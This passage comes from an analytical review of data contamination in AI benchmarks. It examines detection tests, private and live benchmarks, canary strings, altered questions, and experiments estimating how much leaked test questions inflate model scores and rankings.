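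A negative result is weak evidence that a model has not seen a benchmark if the test misses many leaks. Suppose half of all models trained on the benchmark, and the test flags 30% of those and 5% of the others. Then 42% of the models that pass trained on it (0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475)). The detection rate may well be lower than 30% for a question that appears once in a large training corpus, since Oren and colleagues detected none of the three complete test sets that their model had seen once.

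## Do hidden, altered and newly written questions solve the problem?

Since detection tests miss many leaks, benchmark builders also try to protect their questions. They hide the answers or the whole test, mark their files so that developers can filter them out of training data, alter old questions, or keep writing new ones. Each method prevents some kinds of leaks but not others.

### Hidden answers

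Some benchmark builders publish the questions and images but keep the answers private and score submissions on a server. *MMBench* (2023) puts about 40% of its 3,217 questions in a development set with public answers and the rest in a test set with confidential ones. The answers to MMMU's 10,500 test questions were also private until the team published them in February 2026, so models trained on data collected since then may have seen them.

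If the answer key is hidden, a crawler that copies the benchmark gets the question and image, (x, i), but not the answer y. The question's original source is unaffected. If the heart question came from a textbook, the builders can keep "C" secret, but the textbook's own key stays in circulation. A developer can also have a strong model answer the public questions and then train on its answers, most of which will be right. A model with web search may find a published answer during the test. Yue and colleagues forbade this for the people who took MMMU for comparison.

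The scores a server reports can reveal some of the hidden answers. MMBench's test set has about 1,930 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 0.05 points. If the server reports two decimals, a developer who changes one answer and resubmits can tell whether the new answer is right. Recovering the whole key this way would take thousands of submissions, which a submission limit prevents. It is harder to stop developers from submitting several versions of a model and publishing the best score. With ten equally good versions and an accuracy of 75%, luck could raise the best score by up to about 1.5 points, though the real gain is probably smaller because versions of one model share many mistakes.

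While MMMU's test answers were secret, researchers could also check for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on the test questions with its accuracy on the 900 validation questions, whose answers were public. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that scores around 60% should show a gap of more than 3.3 points only about one time in twenty. A larger lead on the validation set would suggest that the model had trained on the public answers. This check no longer works for models trained since the test answers were released.

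### Private questions

Other builders also hide their test questions. *MMVU* (2025), a benchmark of questions about expert-level videos, has 3,000 examples, 2,000 of them hidden. *NitiBench+* (2026), a text benchmark of Thai legal cases, publishes 498 cases and never releases the 500 in its test set. Its builders run every model on the leaderboard themselves and keep another 672 cases in reserve, which could replace the test set if it leaked.

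Private questions are now common in general rankings as well. According to *NitiBench+*, private test sets and held-out answers make up 60% of the Intelligence Index, a combined score published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses new questions and keeps most of them private. Its 544 prompts, some with images, test simple tasks such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote the original prompts in May and June 2026 and have published about 20% of the final set. Models whose training data ends before May 2026 cannot have seen the wording, and later models should have seen only the public part.

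Testing a closed model on private questions normally means sending them to its developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer to train on them, but outsiders can't verify that the developer complies. Kelly and colleagues tried out their original prompts on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept the prompts that at least one model got wrong at least once in four attempts. They work at Google, whose models are in the comparison, so readers have to trust that the private prompts stay out of Google's training data.

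A partly private benchmark allows the same kind of comparison as MMMU's two sets. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 public questions and a private set, and a model that does much better on the public questions has probably trained on them. Humanity's First Exam is too small for this comparison to detect a modest effect. With about 109 public and 435 private prompts, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4.3 points for a model that scores 80%, so a gap of 8 points could still be chance. The true standard error is probably larger because the prompts come in groups of four close variants.

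### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that builders put in a benchmark's files so that developers can find and discard any training document that contains it. *NitiBench+* includes one in every file it releases. Searching for the string takes little compute and avoids the false matches that n-grams and image hashes produce, because no ordinary page contains the code by accident. The string can also reveal a leak later, since a model that can complete the code from its first few characters almost certainly trained on a text that included it.

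This protection works only if developers look for the string and copies of the questions still contain it. Copies often lack the string because it is part of the file, not of each question. A student who posts a screenshot of the heart question shares the drawing and the wording without the string, and someone who types the question into a forum also leaves it out.

Converting a dataset can also remove its canary code. The FineVision team merged three circulating versions of AI2D into one subset, and if a conversion like this keeps only the questions, answers and images, it drops any code stored elsewhere in the original files. The paraphrased GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data would probably have passed a canary filter too, because a model rewriting a question is unlikely to copy a code that appears beside it.

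Images are especially hard to mark. A builder can write the string into an image file's metadata, but many websites remove metadata when they resave an image. A code printed on the image would survive a screenshot, but developers would have to read the text in every training image to find it, and the code might interfere with the tested models' answers. Neither method can mark the original images on the exam or textbook pages that the questions came from.

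### Altered questions

Benchmark builders can change a question that has leaked. Yang and colleagues built a system that does this automatically. GPT-4V suggests an object to add to the image or remove from it without affecting the answer, and an image editor makes the change. The system can also extend the picture beyond its borders. To change the wording, it replaces words with synonyms, rephrases the question as a different kind of user might ask it, or adds helpful or irrelevant text about the image.

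InternVL-2, one of the VLMs that Yang and colleagues test, then checks whether the original answer is still correct. If not, the system tries again. After five failures it keeps the original item, so an altered benchmark may contain some unaltered questions.

The table shows how each change affected GPT-4o's score, in percentage points. The figures are calculated from the published scores because a few of the differences printed in the paper don't match those scores.

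| Change | Expected difficulty | SEED-Bench | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an object | Harder | −6.7 | −5.1 | −6.5 |
| Remove an object | Easier | +0.5 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| Extend the picture | Harder | −3.9 | −2.1 | −5.3 |
| Replace words | Harder | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Rephrase the question | Harder | −1.7 | −1.5 | −6.6 |
| Add helpful text | Easier | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Add irrelevant text | Harder | −2.9 | −6.3 | −4.2 |

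Most other models followed this pattern. Yang and colleagues see the drops as consistent with contamination, but difficulty explains the pattern better. A picture with an object removed is as new to the model as one with an object added. If the original scores had depended on remembering the exact picture, both changes should have lowered them, yet removing an object usually raised them slightly. The experiments with extended pictures also suggest difficulty. Average accuracy kept falling as the picture grew from 1.25 to 2 times its original size, even though the smallest extension already made it a new image.

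The largest drop from any single change came from replacing words, which lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's score on MME from 74.4% to 39.3%. MME consists of yes/no questions, so the new score is below the 50% expected from random guessing. This looks like a different kind of failure, in which the model may have stopped replying in a form that the scoring program could read.

Combining changes can also alter the models' ranking. With an added object and irrelevant text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on MMBench fell from 82.4% to 69.0%, taking it from fourth of eight models to last. The model may simply be easier to distract than the others. To isolate the effect of memorization, researchers would have to make the same changes to questions that the models had certainly never seen and compare the drops in score.

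A more basic problem with this design is that all seven changes preserve the answer, so a model that remembers the answer and still recognizes the item gets full credit. The speed-limit sign in Park and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, avoids this because the new picture makes the old answer wrong. Yang and colleagues found far less overlap with training data after their hardest combination of changes. But their search measures how similar the images and captions are, and a model may still recognize an altered photograph that falls below the similarity threshold.

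### How live benchmarks produce new questions

A live benchmark replaces its questions regularly. Two multimodal examples use language models to write the questions, which makes frequent updates affordable. *LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) uses figures and tables from new papers in the online research archive arXiv. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses recent images from the web and covers the same skills as MMBench.

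| | LiveXiv | MMBench-Live |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 16,328 questions from 250 papers (first version) | About 5,900 questions |
| Question writers | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash |
| Automatic check | Blind test, then a second VLM | Image tools and a text-only model |
| Human check | 1,000 questions | 10% of images, sampled three times |
| Updates | Monthly, as planned in 2024 | No fixed interval; 1 to 2 hours each |
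| Cost of writing an update | – | About $30 |

LiveXiv's pipeline has five steps:

1. A program downloads papers from chosen fields whose licences allow distribution.
2. It finds the figures, tables and captions in each PDF and crops the images.
3. GPT-4o describes each figure with the help of its caption and then writes questions about it. For tables, it receives the underlying data as well as the image.
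4. Llama-3.1-70B answers the questions several times without the images. The program deletes those that it consistently gets right, about 30%.
5. Claude Sonnet sees the image, question and answer, and the program deletes the question if Claude disagrees with the answer.

In a small manual check, the last step reduced the proportion of questions with wrong answers by 38.5% and removed 6.15% of the valid ones. More than half of the faulty questions therefore seem to have remained, but they may not have affected the scores much. On 1,000 manually verified questions, the models' scores differed from those on the full set by 2.3 points on average for figures and 2.1 for tables. With 500 questions of each type, sampling error alone would produce an average difference of about 1.8 points.

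MMBench-Live uses a VLM to examine sample questions for each of the 20 skills in the original MMBench and list what their pictures have in common, such as the frequent use of maps in questions about location. It then collects images from selected websites, recent Flickr uploads and a Google image search limited to the past year. It judges the first ten results of each search and, if fewer than seven suit the task, rewrites the query, in at most three rounds.

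For each image, the question writers produce a question, an answer and a plan for finding the answer. Separate programs carry out the plan by detecting objects, estimating distances or reading text. A language model that cannot see the image must then reach the same answer from the programs' output. Liu and colleagues checked answers by hand and found 96.06% correct. At that rate, about 230 answers in the full set would be wrong.

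### The cost of retesting old models

The $30 covers only the writing of new questions. A ranking also needs every model's score on them, and some older models may no longer be available. Shabtay and colleagues therefore retest a few models and estimate the scores of the rest. They use the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each model i a skill θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ:

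P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

A model whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its skill is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. To choose which models to retest, the researchers pick old questions at several levels of difficulty. For each, they select the model whose chance of success is closest to 50%, because its result is the hardest to predict. They use these models' answers to the new questions to estimate how difficult the questions are, then use the formula to predict the other models' scores. Retesting three to five of up to 19 models was usually enough to estimate the scores and rankings.

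This cuts retesting by 75% to 85%, but it weakens the protection against contamination. The predictions assume a model's skill on old questions carries over to new ones. If contamination inflated a model's old scores, its estimated skill is too high, and so is its predicted score on questions it has never seen. A drop in its score can show up only if the model takes the new test.

### What happened to the scores and rankings

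On the first version of LiveXiv, Claude Sonnet led with 75.4% on figures and 83.5% on tables, and Qwen2-VL came second with 66.6% and 62.1%. Claude had helped choose the questions, which Shabtay and colleagues warn may favour it. They found the same ranking when GPT-4o and Claude swapped roles, so this bias is probably not the main reason for Claude's lead.

Shabtay and colleagues also compared each model's average rank on LiveXiv with its average rank on three older benchmarks, ChartQA, DocVQA and AI2D. InternLM-XComposer2.5 fell from 5.0 on the older benchmarks to 9.5 on LiveXiv, while Phi-3-vision rose from 9.0 to 6.0. They suggest that the falls may indicate contamination of the older tests. But reading a scanned letter or a primary-school diagram takes different skills from reading a figure in a biology paper, so uncontaminated models could change rank too.

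Another of their experiments is more informative. They applied the same pipeline to papers from around 2010, which had been online for more than a decade when developers trained these models. The table compares accuracy on figures. (It leaves out the models in the middle of the published table, where some names and scores seem to be mismatched.)

| Model | Papers from around 2010 | Recent papers |
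|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 75 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67 | 66.6 |
| Idefics3 | 54 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 60.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5 | 49 | 48.1 |

If seeing a paper's figures and captions in training gave a model a large advantage, it should score higher on the old papers. None of these models scored more than a point higher on them, and GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. The older figures may be harder, which could hide an advantage, and nobody has shown that the models trained on them. Still, the result suggests that a newly written question offers some protection even when its image is old.

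MMBench-Live changed the rankings less. Across six open VLMs, the rank correlation between average scores on the old and new benchmarks was 0.83. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the update preserved what MMBench measures. The similar rankings also give little sign that contamination distorted the old one, though six models are too few to say much about either point.

The choice of model in the pipeline also affects the ranking. In the main version, Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.10%, about four questions ahead of DeepSeek-VL at 83.04%, and Qwen3-VL scored 80.41%. Liu and colleagues then used Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL instead of GPT models to describe the tasks and collect the images. Qwen3-VL's score rose by 2.0 points to 82.45%, which put it in first place, while the other five models lost between 2.2 and 3.1 points. A model may be better at interpreting images that it selected itself.

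New questions are not necessarily hard. InstructBLIP, a VLM from 2023, scored 73.85% on MMBench-Live but only 23.6% on LiveXiv's figures and 19.1% on its tables.

### Does a live benchmark reduce signs of memory?

Liu and colleagues tested this with PaCoST, a method that compares a model's confidence in its answer to a question with its confidence when the question is paraphrased. Higher confidence on the original wording may be a sign that the model has memorized the question. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average difference in confidence, which is measured from 0 to 1, was 0.0118 on MMBench and 0.0060 on MMBench-Live. The gap between the two benchmarks is unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 2.5), but its cause is less clear.

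Qwen2.5-VL is older than the models that wrote MMBench-Live, so it can't have trained on these questions. Yet even the 0.0060 is statistically significant. The method evidently detects something besides memorization, perhaps paraphrases that are slightly less natural than the originals.

Yang and colleagues' altered images raise the same doubt, because they produced differences of 0.038 to 0.042, more than three times as large as those for the unaltered MMBench. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that live updates reduce memorization better than image editing does. But if the measure tracked memory, these results would mean that editing the images made the model remember the questions better. Liu and colleagues also describe PaCoST as indirect evidence that can't detect leaked images.

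The better argument for MMBench-Live is the date of its questions, but this doesn't fully protect the images from contamination. Google's one-year window can include pictures from before a recent model's training cutoff, and an upload date doesn't show a photograph's age. The published examples include a view of the Louvre and a California warning sign. The correct answer about the sign is "Cancer, birth defects, or other reproductive harm", which is the standard wording of such signs. A model trained on that wording could choose it without reading the picture.

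### New questions that old knowledge can answer

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, measured how often this happens in fact-checking. They collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed in the last three months of 2025. They then asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory and compared the evidence in it with the evidence in the published article. A claim counted as contaminated for a model if the two sets of evidence were similar enough on all three measures used.

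The share ranged from 17.09% for GPT-5.2 to 29.30% for Qwen3.5-122B. One claim, published in December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. This had happened in Scarborough in 2022. Another claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model could reject this using his year of birth and the minimum age for senators, even though nobody had made the claim before the model's training cutoff. Qwen3.5's cutoff is unknown, so it may also have trained on some of the articles.

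He and colleagues next let the models check the claims with web search. They scored the models by Macro-F1, which balances missed and false verdicts and gives every type of verdict equal weight. All six models scored higher on the contaminated claims, by 2.22 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and up to 11.34 for Gemini 3 Flash. The differences for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 were not statistically significant.

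These figures compare two groups of claims, so they overstate the effect on a whole benchmark. Qwen3.5 had the largest gap, with 74.62% accuracy on the contaminated claims and 63.74% on the rest. Only 29.30% of the claims were contaminated, so its overall accuracy was about 3.2 points higher than its accuracy on the rest. Even this may overstate the advantage from prior knowledge. Well-documented facts are also easier to find with a search engine, so a model without that knowledge might do better on these claims too.

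"Contamination" here means that the model already knew the evidence, which the definitions in the first section would count as subject knowledge. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as a fault because they want to test whether a system can find evidence about new events. In an exam, however, prior knowledge is usually part of what the test measures. For example, a new drawing of the heart with new labels still requires a model to know which chamber pumps blood into the aorta. Prior knowledge becomes a problem only when it lets the model answer without the drawing, and a recent date does not prevent that.

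### Do private and live benchmarks stay useful for longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate the best models. It found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advises benchmark builders not to rely on private test sets alone.

Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

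R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²),

where SE is the standard error of the difference. S is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart, and the researchers call a benchmark highly saturated if S is at least 0.7. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were.

The evidence on private benchmarks is thin because only four of the study's 60 benchmarks were private. If four benchmarks are picked at random from the 60, there is a 6% to 7% chance that none is saturated. So even if all four private benchmarks had stayed unsaturated, the result would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The study also includes no multimodal benchmarks.

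Regular updates did not prevent saturation either. On LiveBench, which draws on new sources to limit contamination, the top five models were within 1.09 points of each other at around 79%, for an S of 0.99. LiveCodeBench, a live programming benchmark, had an S of 0.77. Akhtar and colleagues cautiously calculate the standard error as if a test of 1,000 questions had only about 32, and both values depend on this. With all 1,000 questions, S would be 0.70 for LiveBench and almost zero for LiveCodeBench.

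Saturation and contamination are separate problems. Contamination can inflate one model's score while the others stay far behind, and several uncontaminated models can reach the same high score because they have become good at the task. Humanity's First Exam was new and mostly private when the top five models answered 96% to 98% of its prompts correctly on a single attempt. To distinguish between these models, Kelly and colleagues gave credit only if a model answered all four variants of a prompt correctly in all four attempts, and their average score fell to 85.8%.

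## How much are published scores inflated?

Inflation depends on how much of a benchmark a model has seen and how much the exposure helps. Let c be the share of questions that were in the training data, m the model's accuracy on those questions, and a the accuracy it would have had without any exposure. If seen and unseen questions are equally hard, the published score is cm + (1 − c)a, and

inflation = cm + (1 − c)a − a = c(m − a).

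| Share seen (c) | Accuracy on seen questions (m) | Accuracy without exposure (a) | Published score | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 70% | 72.5% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 27.5 |
| 10% | 98% | 90% | 90.8% | 0.8 |

The model in the second row scores only 5 points below the one in the first, but without exposure the gap would be 30 points. The model in the third row would have answered nearly every question correctly without exposure, so memorization raises its score only a little.

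### Why outsiders cannot fill in the formula

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, so they don't know c. Without a list of the leaked questions, they can't measure m either. Dates can only occasionally rule out exposure. *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* (2026) compared the release dates of its datasets with the training cutoffs of the models it tested. This ruled out exposure for GPT-4o on one dataset, but not for most other model-dataset pairs, because developers of leading models don't publish a cutoff for every version.

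A developer can count the overlapping questions and measure m, but can only estimate a unless it trains a second copy of the model without those questions. A single value of c also combines leaks that raise accuracy by different amounts. Suppose 30% of the questions leaked without their answers, which raised accuracy on them by 1 point, and another 5% leaked with their figures and solutions, which raised it by 25 points. The inflation is 0.30 × 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.55 points, and about four fifths of it comes from the 5%.

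### Comparing overlapping and clean questions

Some developers have published comparisons of their models' scores on test questions found in the training data and on the rest. An early example with images is *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), in which Radford, Kim and colleagues searched the training images of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, for near-copies of test images from 35 datasets. The largest overlap was 21.5%, on a dataset that asks in which country a photograph was taken, but it raised accuracy on that whole dataset by only about 0.2 points. By the formula, accuracy on the overlapping photographs rose by about 1 point (0.2 / 0.215). The training captions often didn't mention the location, so CLIP had often seen the picture without the answer.

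For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI scored GPT-4 on each exam with and without the questions it had found in the training data, and reported the lower score. The report concluded that contamination had "very little effect on the reported results", which later researchers have often challenged. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues quote this conclusion in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). They also cite an estimate by the developers of Llama 3 that contamination may have raised scores by up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two text-only tests of everyday reasoning.

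These comparisons can mislead if the overlapping questions are easier or harder than the rest. Let aₛ be the accuracy the model would have had on the overlapping questions without exposure, and a꜀ its accuracy on the clean ones. The difference between the full score and the clean score is

c(m − a꜀) = c(m − aₛ) + c(aₛ − a꜀).

A model can score higher on the full benchmark than on the clean questions simply because the overlapping questions are easier. If a fifth of the questions overlap with the training data, and the model would have scored 80% on them without having seen them and 70% on the clean ones, its full score is 72%. The comparison then shows 2 points of inflation when there is none. This could easily happen with exam questions, since the most widely copied ones probably cover the most familiar topics. The search for overlap may also miss leaked questions and count them as clean,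 which makes inflation look smaller.

### JEE Advanced before and after the training cutoff

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on annual exam papers from before and after its training cutoff. *mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) uses JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The study gave 17 VLMs screenshots of 1,460 questions in English and Hindi, about 30% of which can't be answered without a figure. It compared the models' scores on the 2019–2024 papers with their scores on the May 2025 paper.

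| Model | Training cutoff | 2019–2024 papers | 2025 paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 84.8 | 79.5 | −5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 82.4 | 80.5 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 81.7 | 77.4 | −4.3 |
| o3 | June 2024 | 77.4 | 72.7 | −4.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 | 52.0 | 43.8 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Unknown | 44.5 | 45.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | 29.5 | 30.6 | +1.1 |

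Mukherjee and Ghosh conclude that any contamination effect is modest, but that closed models depend more on memorization than open ones. The second conclusion is doubtful because Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, had the largest drop in score. Several other open models scored close to random guessing on every exam paper, so their scores had little room to fall.

Even the larger drops could be due to chance. The 2025 set has 190 items, but these are apparently about 95 different questions in two languages. For a model that scores around 80%, the difference between its scores on the old and new papers then has a standard error of up to 4.4 points. Mukherjee and Ghosh also did not adjust for difficulty, so the drops may reflect a harder 2025 paper.

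If the drops do reflect memory, its effect seems limited. Coaching institutes publish worked solutions to every past paper, so c could be close to 1 for the older papers. GPT-5's scores on them would then be inflated by about 5 points, even though nearly every question and answer was available to copy.

### Chinese and Vietnamese school exams

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison in *LiveK12Bench*, using Chinese high-school exam papers in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. They compared results on 358 questions sampled from around June 2025 with results on papers from March 2026. The averages below are calculated from the exam scores they published for each subject.

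| Model | June 2025 papers | March 2026 papers | Lead on older papers | Lead in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.1 | 83.4 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.7 | 79.7 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 68.7 | 64.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7 | 54.7 | 7.0 | 10.3 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the higher scores on older exam papers to contamination, arguing that the two sets of papers differ only in date. They matched the sets by subject and by whether questions have images, but they don't describe matching them by difficulty. All five models answered the same questions, so if the older papers were easier, all five would score higher on them.

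Mukherjee and Ghosh give GPT-5's training cutoff as September 2024, too early for its pretraining data to include either set, so it can serve as a rough control. It still scored 4.7 points higher on the older papers. If that gap comes from a difference in difficulty, it is enough to explain the gaps for Gemini and Claude and nearly all of Kimi's. Only Qwen3-VL-8B has a clearly larger gap, and weaker models may lose more on harder papers. The gap was also largest in mathematics for all five models, although only a fifth of the benchmark's mathematics questions have images, compared with more than four fifths in physics. There is little sign here that memorized images raised the scores.

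The difficulty of the Vietnamese school-leaving exam can change greatly from one year to the next. In Economics and Law, a mark of 6 out of 10 beat 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, therefore converted the marks of eight models into percentiles among the candidates who sat the same paper. After this adjustment, they found no significant change between 2025 and 2026.

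This is the best attempt of the three to control for difficulty, but it assumes that exam papers that are harder for people are also harder for models. Nguyen and colleagues' own results contradict this. Across 18 exam papers, the average human mark and the mark of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, had a rank correlation of 0.04. Qwen scored full marks on the 2025 mathematics paper, which candidates found hardest. Only 77 of the 632 questions have figures, so the result is weak evidence about whether models remember images.

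### When a single sitting is not enough

Some recent multimodal exam results have no results from an earlier sitting to compare them with. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. One of its tests has 168 problems from the 2025 Math Kangaroo, an international school competition. Each problem is a single image containing the text, the figure and the answer options. GPT-5.5 scored 94.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 72.3%.

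All three models came out well after the competition, so they may have trained on the problems. But the team translated an Albanian version into English and took new screenshots, so exact copies are less likely to be in the training data. The test covers only one year, so it can't be used to estimate inflation. Dekoninck and colleagues have since retired it, along with their other competition tests, because of saturation and contamination concerns. They replaced it with text-only questions from new research papers, released in successive editions. A model's scores on editions from before and after its release are "almost always very consistent", which suggests little inflation over a few months.

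Testing a model on a new exam rules out training on its questions only if the exam was held after the model's release. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that a stated cutoff usually describes pretraining data, while developers may add later material in post-training. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a cutoff of January 2025, but Google released it in February 2026, seven months after IPhO 2025, so its post-training data could have included the olympiad's questions.

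### Old and new exams in text

Text-only exams provide more comparisons, with mixed results. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), which uses Taiwanese law exams, no model's accuracy changed much from 2020 to 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 80.1% and 82.1%. This may only mean that the exams from all five years had leaked equally, since most of the models were trained later. GPT-4o is more informative because its documented training cutoff, October 2023, precedes the 2024 exam. It scored 66.1% on the 2024 questions and averaged 66.3% on those from the four earlier years.

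Mathematics competitions show larger differences. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on problems from before its cutoff than on later ones. The advantage was consistent for the International Mathematical Olympiad but mixed or reversed for two regional olympiads, so differences in difficulty probably contribute to the gap.

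In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a reasoning model solved 58.5% of problems from the 1983–2024 editions of AIME, an American school competition, but only 36.7% of those from 2025, which came after its training cutoff. The paper attributes the drop to unfinished reasoning. The model reached a conclusion on 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and all its conclusions on the new ones were correct. The paper cites memorization as a possible explanation only for old problems that the model answered correctly without finishing its reasoning, which account for about 2.5 percentage points.

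That explanation may understate the role of memory. A model that recognizes a problem may recall the method and finish sooner, so exposure could itself raise the completion rate. The 2025 set has only 30 problems, too few to settle the question.

### Repetition, model size and forgetting

Controlled experiments can measure both m and a because researchers choose the training data. The largest of these experiments use only text. Bordt and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, inserting questions from seven benchmarks at random points in the training data and holding out other questions from the same benchmarks as a control. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by Chinchilla scaling.

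| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

The "never seen" column estimates a, and the other columns give m. For the largest model, four copies raised accuracy on the exposed questions by 15.5 points. If a tenth of a benchmark had leaked in this way, the model's overall score would rise by about 1.6 points.

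More training data weakens the effect of contamination. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on 15 times the recommended amount of data, 12 copies of the test questions no longer made a detectable difference. In another run, they inserted all the copies during one early stretch of training, and even the effect of 144 copies disappeared after further training on five times the recommended amount. Many current models are trained on more than ten times the recommended amount, so they may forget much of their early training data.

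The researchers also inserted four copies of four benchmarks into the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ the strength of the decay, the share of an update from step s that directly remains at step t is

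w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ)(1 − γₛ₊₂λ) … (1 − γₜλ).

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of a training update's contribution to the model's weights remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this. Bordt and colleagues therefore estimate that Llama 3 405B has forgotten the first tenth of its training data. They extrapolate from much smaller models and present the estimate as a heuristic.

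Models may forget exam questions less easily than these results suggest. The models retained questions best when the copies were spread throughout training, as copies of a popular problem would be if dozens of homework sites had posted it. Developers also tend to use selected question-and-answer data late in training, leaving little further training to erase it.

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, found the same effect of spacing in machine translation. They added test sentences to the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and measured translation quality in BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to a reference translation. Adding sentences together with their translations raised scores by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Adding only the originals or only the translations had small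 and inconsistent effects. This fits the distinction between leaking a question alone and leaking it with its answer, although nobody has repeated the experiment at this scale with images.

To check whether the models had become better translators, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested them on sentences from the following year's test. Scores rose by up to 26 points more on the leaked sentences than on the new ones, so most of the improvement was inflation.

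They conclude that larger models are more sensitive to contamination. But both models were trained on the same 325 billion tokens, about 16 times the recommended amount for the smaller model and only twice the recommended amount for the larger. Bordt and colleagues' results suggest that this difference would make the larger model retain more of the contaminated data. When developers increase model size and training data together, as they usually do, the effect of size is less clear.

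### Can inflation put models in the wrong order?

Contamination doesn't change a ranking if it affects all models equally. If two models have seen the same share of a benchmark and answer those questions equally well, the difference between their scores is

S₁ − S₂ = (1 − c)(a₁ − a₂).

When two models have seen the same share of a benchmark's questions in training and do equally well on them, the gap between their scores shrinks, but the better model stays ahead. The order can change when one model has seen more of the questions than the other. Suppose one model would score 75% without exposure and has seen 5% of the questions, while another would score 70% and has seen 30%. If both get 95% of the seen questions right, their published scores are 76.0% and 77.5%, which puts the weaker model ahead.

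Experiments give good reason to think that inflation can be this large. Bordt and colleagues found that a few copies of test questions in the training data raised accuracy on those questions by 15 points or more. Song and colleagues found that training on a small amount of ScienceQA raised the score on the exposed questions by 9 points. Developers also collect and filter data differently, so their models are unlikely to have had equal exposure.

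Rankings sometimes reverse on newer tests. Mukherjee and Ghosh list InternVL3.5-30B ahead of Gemma 3 27B by 10.7 points on MMMU and 17.6 on MathVista, but behind it by 11.8 on the 2025 JEE paper. Much of the reversal comes from language, which weakens it as evidence of contamination in the older benchmarks. According to their breakdown by language, InternVL3.5 answered about 27% of the questions correctly in English and 10% in Hindi, compared with 33% and 26% for Gemma. The gap of about 6 points in English could be chance with so few questions.

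The evidence for small effects comes mostly from comparisons with new material. The strongest models scored 2 to 5 points lower on the unseen JEE Advanced paper but still led Llama 4 Maverick by at least about 29 points. In the FineVision experiments, removing matching images from the training data lowered scores by 1.6 to 3.7 points. In the fact-checking study, prior knowledge added about 3 points to the most affected model's overall score. These three estimates measure different things, and each could be too high or too low, but none is close to 27.5 points.

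New benchmarks tend to rank models in much the same order as old ones. MMBench-Live did, although Liu and colleagues found a much weaker rank correlation for scores on individual skills (0.43) than for the models' average scores (0.83). A stable overall ranking doesn't prove that scores are accurate, because contamination that inflated every model's score equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

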